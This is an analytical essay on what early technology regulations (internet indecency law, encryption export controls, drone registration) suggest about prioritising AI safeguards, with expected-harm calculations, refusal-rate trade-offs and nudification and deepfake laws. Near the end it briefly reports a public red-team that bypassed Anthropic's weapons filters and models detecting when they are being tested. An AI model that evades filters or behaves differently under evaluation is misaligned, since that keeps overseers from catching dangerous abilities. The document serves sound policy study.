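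In *ACLU v. Reno* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found no evidence that sexual material was the main type of content online, and concluded that users seldom came across it by accident. Better figures than Rimm's might have calmed the public debate, but the Senate had already voted before his study appeared.

The law's effect on other speakers was a larger problem. A website could defend itself by checking visitors' ages with a credit card or password. The Critical Path AIDS Project, which published explicit advice on safer sex, received 3,300 hits a day, and another witness paid $1 for each card check. At that price, the project would have owed about $99,000 a month if every hit had required a check. The real cost would have been lower, because one visitor can produce several hits, but the project had only one full-time and one part-time employee.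 The judges also found that perhaps 40 per cent or more of Internet content came from abroad, where American prosecutors would have struggled to reach its publishers.

The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in 1997 (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*). The Court accepted the aim of protecting children but held that the government could have used less restrictive means (Teaching American History, *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*). One alternative was filtering software for parents, such as Cyber Patrol, a leading product that blocked about 7,000 sites. But such programs could not recognise a sexual picture that had no suggestive text with it unless someone had already added the site to the block list.

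Because the courts blocked these provisions so quickly, nobody knows whether they would have protected children. Some of the objections were also temporary. In 1996, for example, websites could not yet verify credit cards over the Internet. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. A site can avoid this requirement by adding other material. With 400 such pages out of 1,000 it must check ages, but if it adds 300 pages on other subjects, the share falls to 31 per cent and it no longer has to.

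Section 230, another part of the 1996 Act, survived. In 1995 a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress did not want to discourage moderation, so it protected online services from most lawsuits over what their users post and over removing offensive material in good faith. Because Section 230 applied to many kinds of services, it later covered social networks and review sites that did not exist in 1996. Supporters credit it with making those businesses possible, while critics say it also protected sites that profited from abuse.

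Brookings cites a 2018 law allowing lawsuits over online sex trafficking as a sign of wider regulation to come. The 1996 Act is a counterexample, because its rule on sexual content was struck down within 17 months while its general protection for online services lasted.

### Encryption as a weapon

The United States treated encryption products as munitions, so companies needed government permission to export them. This made sense when armies and diplomats were the main users. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), the government wanted to influence what companies developed and to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, because strong encryption would make foreign messages harder to read.

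Officials adjusted the rules to civilian use by allowing exports of encryption of any strength for banking, partly because banks were then the main customers for it. This exemption is the clearest case of a rule based on a dominant use, and it gave banks the protection they needed. But it did not cover most of the businesses that would soon send card numbers and private records over the Internet.

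From 1992 companies could also export ordinary software fairly easily if it used a 40-bit key, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a 40-bit message in eight days. It was a test order sent to Netscape's online shop. A few months later, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with one $83,000 computer that tried about 830,000 keys a second. Testing every key at that speed would take

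2⁴⁰ / 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds

or about 15 days. Each extra bit doubles the time, so a 56-bit key like the one in DES would have taken the same machine about 2,750 years, if it could test DES keys equally fast.

The controls probably achieved some of the delay the government wanted. The National Research Council concluded that they had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, because American companies made over half of all information technology sales and few foreign firms offered general software with encryption built in. But few Americans used encryption either, so a lack of interest probably explains some of the slow growth abroad. Meanwhile, major foreign powers built their own systems.

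The controls also had drawbacks. One multinational told the council that intruders had copied files from its support office in China, where export rules had made it difficult to install encryption. *It Came From Planet Clipper* argues that the controls probably slowed the spread of cryptography inside the United States too.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed a different approach for telephones, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls strongly. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority. Using the chip was voluntary. Only two of 320 public comments on the proposal were favourable, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a critical history of these policies. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose a code to which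 the government held the keys. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while disabling the government's access.

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the final blow to the chip. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that industry's warning about lost growth was the deciding factor. Both could be right, because the second explanation is about the wider policy of storing keys for investigators, which the government pursued for several years after the chip failed.

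### Weak ciphers left behind

The US government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and lifted nearly all limits on retail products in 1999. By then, engineers had built the weak export ciphers into the standard software for secure websites, and many servers still accepted them in 2015.

The FREAK attack, which researchers announced that March, exploited this. An attacker who could intercept a connection changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a weak 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then break the key and read or alter the traffic. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put the cost of breaking a key at about $100.

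Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable to the attack on the day of the announcement. A week later the share was 6.5 per cent, though the US Senate's website was still listed as vulnerable. In May, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) described a related attack, Logjam, which initially affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular sites. These scans counted vulnerable servers, not attacks, so they do not show how much harm the old rules caused.

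Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted its rules before engineers designed the 1996 version of the web's security software. Officials in the early 1990s needed a forecast of who would use encryption next. Counting current users would not have helped them much, because banks were still the leading civilian customers and online shops barely existed.

### Registering drones

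In December 2015, the FAA began requiring owners of drones weighing more than 250 grams to register, ahead of the very large sales it expected that Christmas. Its main concern was hobbyists flying near aircraft. Recreational flying was probably the most common use of drones in the United States, but only a small part of it was dangerous.

The evidence of danger came largely from pilots' reports of drone sightings. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, a hobbyists' group with an interest in light regulation, reviewed 764 of the reports and found that only 27, or 3.5 per cent, explicitly described a near miss. Better data might have made registration seem less urgent, but registration cost only $5, and one collision with an airliner could kill hundreds of people.

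Registration helps identify an owner only if someone recovers the drone. The FAA therefore added remote identification, which it began enforcing fully in March 2024. Most drones must now broadcast their own position and that of the pilot or take-off point. This helps police find careless pilots, but a smuggler can build a drone without a transmitter. The weight limit for registration also affected design. In 2019 DJI released a drone that weighed 249 grams, just under the limit.

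The FAA still receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports. Nobody knows how many reports there would be without the rules, because the number of drones has grown.

DJI's own identification system broadcast the positions of its drones' pilots, which let police and airports locate them. In 2022 Ukrainian officials complained that Russian forces were using the system to find Ukrainian pilots.

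### Would better usage data have changed the rules?

The answers in the last column are judgements, because nobody can rerun these decisions with better data.

| Rule | Use that prompted it | Dominant at the time? | Would better usage data have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainz order, 1485 | Religious books in German | No | Probably not |
| Sony ruling, 1984 | Home taping | Yes | Possibly, under the dissent's test |
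| Indecency provisions, 1996 | Online pornography | No | Probably not |
| Banking exemption for encryption | Bank payments | Yes, among civilian uses | No |
| Limits on other encryption exports | Foreign governments' secret messages | Earlier, but not by the 1990s | Perhaps slightly |
| Drone registration, 2015 | Hobbyists flying near aircraft | No, though recreational flying was | Perhaps its timing |

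The banking exemption and the Sony ruling are the best candidates for early rules that worked. But both protected a common use rather than trying to stop a harmful one, so they are weak evidence that a safeguard aimed at an early harm will succeed. Film ratings, which Brookings offers as a model for later rules, are not an early case, because the American system dates from 1968, when cinema was more than seventy years old.

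These few cases are also well known partly because people fought over them. A safeguard that prevented harm would attract less attention, so this list probably makes early rules look worse than they were. None of the cases has a good comparison group, such as a similar country with the same technology but no rule. People also disagree about what counts as failure. An intelligence official might think several years of readable foreign messages justified the export limits, even after FREAK.

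## Using early evidence to set priorities for AI safeguards

Governments and companies cannot build every AI safeguard at once. To decide which to build first, they have to compare harms that differ in how often they happen and how bad they are.

### Expected harm

The expected harm from a use of AI is

number of uses × chance that a use causes harm × severity of the harm

Usage share affects only the first factor, the number of uses, which is the total volume multiplied by the usage share. A log that sorts messages by topic can't be used to estimate the other two factors.

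The United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT handled over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At that volume, the 1.9 per cent of messages about relationships and personal reflection comes to 47.5 million a day, and the 0.4 per cent for games and role-play comes to 10 million. The other figures in this example are invented.

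Suppose that one relationship message in a million causes harm, and that the harm is as bad as losing $1,000. The expected harm each day is

47.5 million × 1/1,000,000 × $1,000 = $47,500

or about $17 million a year. On the same assumptions, role-play would cause just under $4 million of harm a year.

Now suppose that 100 people a year try to use AI to make a biological weapon. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out an attack that would have failed without AI, and such an attack would kill 10,000 people. If each death counts as $10 million, which is only one possible weight, the expected harm each year is

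100 × 1/100,000 × $100 billion = $100 million

If each would-be attacker sent 100 messages, about one in every 91 million messages would come from an attacker. A random sample of 1.1 million messages, the size Chatterji and colleagues used, would have about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one.

The attempts at a weapon rank first on these assumptions, but the order changes easily.

| Assumption changed | Relationship messages, harm a year | Weapon attempts, harm a year |
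|---|---|---|
| None | $17 million | $100 million |
| Relationship messages double their usage share | $35 million | $100 million |
| One relationship message in 100,000 causes harm | $173 million | $100 million |
| Each weapon attempt has a 1 in 1 million chance | $17 million | $10 million |
| An attack would kill 1 million people | $17 million | $10 billion |

Doubling the usage share leaves the order unchanged, while a tenfold change in either probability reverses it. Usage share is also the number researchers know best. Nobody has good enough evidence to tell a 1 in 100,000 chance of a successful attack from a 1 in 1 million chance.

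The annual average also doesn't show how often each harm would occur. Under the starting assumptions, an attack would happen about once in a thousand years, so in nearly every year all the observable harm would come from the relationship messages.

### The value of a safeguard

The most harmful use is not always the best place to build a safeguard. The value of a safeguard is

harm prevented − cost − value of the legitimate use it blocks

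The harm prevented has to be a net figure. If a ban stops people from making 1,000 fake images on one site but they make 800 of them on another, the ban has prevented 200.

There is so much legitimate use that even a small rise in refusals can block many legitimate requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports Anthropic's tests of filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The filters cut the success rate of automated attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic, an increase small enough to be chance, and used about 24 per cent more computing power. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, 0.38 per cent would be 9.5 million messages a day.

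The next table uses the starting assumptions above and a value of one cent for each legitimate message. The costs are invented, and so is the assumption that the weapons filter halves the risk of an attack.

| Safeguard | Harm prevented a year | Cost | Legitimate use blocked | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all relationship messages | $17 million | $1 million | $173 million | −$157 million |
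| Intervene in one relationship message in 10,000, preventing a third of the harm | $6 million | $2 million | under $0.1 million | +$4 million |
| Weapons filter that wrongly refuses 0.38% of all messages | $50 million | $20 million | $35 million | −$5 million |
| Weapons filter that wrongly refuses 0.1% of all messages | $50 million | $20 million | $9 million | +$21 million |

Making the filter more accurate turns it from a loss into the best option on the list. The calculation also makes the decision easier, because a decision maker needs only to judge whether each attempt has more than about a 1 in 170,000 chance of success. Above that level, the more accurate filter is worth building.

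### Frequent harms or catastrophic ones

People who work on AI policy disagree about which harms to address first. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks. They wanted regulators to address harms from systems already in use, including the exploitation of workers and a flood of synthetic media. The best argument for their position is that frequent harms have known victims. Officials can count the victims, introduce a safeguard, and change it if the count doesn't fall.

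Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited researchers, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The best argument for giving such risks priority comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2002 that societies usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, which fails if the first error is catastrophic. The weakness of this position is the uncertainty of its estimates. In the example above, expected harm from weapon attempts ranges from $10 million to $10 billion a year, so someone who has already decided what to fund can pick whichever figure supports that decision.

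Other researchers would start with general measures such as monitoring, incident reporting and outside testing. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments should adopt rules that produce evidence rather than wait for evidence before adopting any. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are much more sceptical about catastrophe, also favour measures that reduce uncertainty and would help under many forecasts. The same monitoring team can catch both a fraudster and someone asking about nerve agents. But incident reports arrive after the harm, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe, and monitoring private conversations reduces privacy.

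Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, as American officials did with weak export ciphers, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The positions conflict less in practice than in debate because different people do much of the work. Police and social media companies deal with fake sexual images, while AI developers build filters against weapons. These efforts compete mostly for legislators' time, developers' safety staff and users' tolerance of refusals. General measures are the best use of these resources when the probabilities are very uncertain, but they cannot replace a filter against an irreversible harm.

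### The EU ban on nudification

The EU has acted on a frequent harm by banning AI nudification apps. The ban took effect on 2 December and also covers child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits supplying or using an AI system to make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

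The ban may reach beyond specialist sites. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the provisional deal that legislators reached in May also covered companies that put a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. Under that wording, a general chatbot such as Grok could break the rule even though nobody built it for nudification.

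*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that people in Germany and Italy could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites on the morning the ban began. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that the tenth, which was governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline. One day is too short to judge a law. But only 6.3 million of the ten sites' more than 38 million visits in October came from the EU, so even if the EU blocked all of its own visitors, the sites would keep about five-sixths of their traffic.

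Proving a breach may be harder than finding the sites. Most ask users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photograph has consented. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. This is good evidence that the sites' checks are weak, but the law protects only identifiable people, so accepting that picture may have been legal. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either full access to how the sites process photographs or legal permission to test them with real photographs donated by volunteers.

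Regulators can also pressure the companies that the sites depend on. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop nudification tools from spreading. At least two of the sites appeared to use Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but they could switch to another model. The Next Web reports that AI Forensics audited small image apps on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and found that only 3 per cent moderated their own output, although Hugging Face's rules forbid non-consensual sexual images. If a government closes one nudification app, the model behind it usually stays online, where other developers can use it.

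A ban can also block legitimate use if it is too broad. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), who condemns both Grok's images and nudification apps, argues that the law is so broad that it clearly violates the US Constitution.

### The Take It Down Act

The United States concentrated on publication. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The consumer regulator, the FTC (2026), enforces this duty and can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. It has opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply and sent warning letters to 12 nudification companies that seemed to have no process for removal requests.

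Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reports that 15 of the 16 platforms it checked had some way to report fake intimate images by the deadline. Indicator could not find one for Apple. Some of the other platforms' forms were hard to locate, and one platform accepted reports only from people with an account.

There is some evidence that a legal duty makes platforms act. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes an experiment on X from before the new legal duty applied. Researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images of people who do not exist. They reported half as copyright violations, and X removed all 25 within 25 hours. They reported the other half under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity, and X removed none in three weeks. By the rule of three, the true removal rate under that policy could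 have been as high as 12 per cent, which is still far below the rate for copyright reports. X already had long experience of copyright claims, so it may respond differently to the new law.

Removing images faster may not reduce how many people make. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened after the House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepFakes shut down a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected posts from three other websites between November 2024 and September 2025. For each section devoted to sexual deepfakes, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections whose combined activity had matched that section's before the events. The estimated effect is the difference in activity between the section and its control after the events.

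| Section | Extra posts a week | Rank among comparison sections |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The ranks come from repeating the analysis on sections that the events should not have affected. A section that ranks first of 51 diverged from its control more than any of the others, which would happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The 4chan result is weaker because the section ranked first of only ten, which would happen by chance 10 per cent of the time. The site had also been offline for 11 days just before the vote.

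The study is good evidence that deepfake posting did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the events caused it to rise. AI image tools were improving throughout the period, which would increase posting in AI sections but have little effect on the ordinary pornography used for comparison. On Website A, the rise began in March, before either event. The data also end nearly eight months before platforms had to remove images on request, so the study can test only how posting responded to the threat of the law, not to the removal duty itself.

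Seizing websites is a more direct approach. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that the sites held sexual images of 1,200 people. Their users may well move to other sites, since MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum.

The main objection to the Take It Down Act is that it may lead platforms to remove legitimate material. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and immunity for mistaken removals create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worries that people will file false reports against trans people, sex workers who consented to their own images, and political speech. Nobody has published figures showing how often this happens.

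### Age checks and crisis responses in chatbots

Companion apps and general chatbots have added safeguards for children and people in distress, partly because of lawsuits. In November 2025 Character.AI, a companion service, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from how they use their accounts, and it applies stricter settings to those it judges to be minors.

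Age estimates produce many false alarms because most users are adults. Suppose 50,000 of a million users are under 18, and the software identifies 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of adults. It will flag 45,000 minors and 47,500 adults. The wrongly flagged adults can usually prove their age, but only by giving a company a photograph or an identity document.

The best evidence on whether age checks work comes from pornography sites. David Lang and colleagues (2025) studied American states that required the checks. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 per cent, while searches for the largest one that didn't rose by 48 per cent. Searches for software that disguises a user's location rose by 24 per cent. These percentages have different baselines, so the checks may still have reduced the total number of searches for pornography sites. The researchers also could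 not tell whether the people searching were children. Teenagers who lose access to one chatbot could similarly switch to another, perhaps one with fewer safeguards.

For users in crisis, the evidence mostly concerns what the chatbot writes. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model met the company's own standard in 91 per cent of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. The responses improved, but the test doesn't measure whether fewer people came to harm.

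Laws have started to require some of these measures. Since January 2026, a California law has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The EU has required chatbots since August to disclose that they are AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Disclosure will help people who mistake a chatbot for a person, but it probably does little for those who become dependent on one, since most of them already know it is AI.

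### Developers' frameworks for severe risks

Many leading developers have also published plans for catastrophic risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a "frontier safety framework" in 2025. The frameworks typically name dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and list the safeguards the company will add if a model has any of those abilities. Most are voluntary, though since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish one and to report serious safety incidents.

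The frameworks have changed what some companies do. Under its framework, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with weapons filters on, although it was not yet sure the model needed them. Without such a commitment, commercial pressure might have led the company to leave the filters off until it had clearer proof.

Whether the frameworks reduce the risk is much less certain. The filters performed well in Anthropic's automated tests, but when the company invited the public to attack them in February 2025, one participant found within about a week a method that worked on all eight test questions. The tests that trigger the safeguards are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when they are being tested, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. A framework also binds only the company that wrote it, so someone whom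 Claude refuses can try an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

### The data that would help most

The largest gaps in the evidence for setting safeguard priorities are in the chance of harm, the effect of each safeguard and the amount of legitimate use it blocks. More detailed counts of what people talk about with AI would improve these priorities very little.

For frequent harms, developers could measure a safeguard's effect with a randomised trial. Suppose a company gives a new crisis response to 10 million users and keeps the old one for another 10 million. If 0.07 per cent of the second group show signs of an acute crisis in a week, that is 7,000 people. If the new response reduces the number by a tenth, the first group will have 6,300. The standard error of the difference is about

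√(7,000 + 6,300) ≈ 115

so a gap of 700 would be far too large to be chance. Messages are an imperfect measure, since some users might only have stopped telling the chatbot how they felt. A smaller group could agree to follow-up interviews to check. Children need separate study because the main ChatGPT usage data leave them out.

Developers could also publish how many accounts they ban for each kind of abuse, what share of attempts they think they catch, and how often they refuse legitimate requests. If several companies used the same categories, researchers could see whether people banned by one provider turn up at another. Companies that host open-weight models would need to take part, because otherwise abuse that had moved to their services would look like abuse that had been prevented.

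Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges platforms to add Take It Down Act figures to their regular transparency reports. The number of removals alone would be a poor measure, because a platform that removes 1,800 of 2,000 fake images reports twice as many removals as one that removes 900 of 1,000, but leaves 200 images online instead of 100. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, recommend judging EU rules by how much abuse they prevent, which means counting the images that remain.

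Their own audit of the European Parliament shows why such counts need clear definitions. It found that one in six women members were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, but manipulated sexual images of only eight members, all women, were online at the time. Many of the other women appeared on pages with a link to a nudification tool beside their name or portrait, or in search results for material that may no longer exist. A regulator repeating the audit each year would need to report these groups separately to see whether the ban was working.

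Nobody can run a trial on biological attacks, and waiting for enough attacks to calculate a rate would mean failing to prevent them. Developers have records of near misses, such as cases where users repeatedly sought help with a weapon, and of how far those users got before someone stopped them. If developers shared counts of these cases with governments in confidence, officials could replace the invented figure of 100 attempts a year in the calculation above with an estimate based on real cases.
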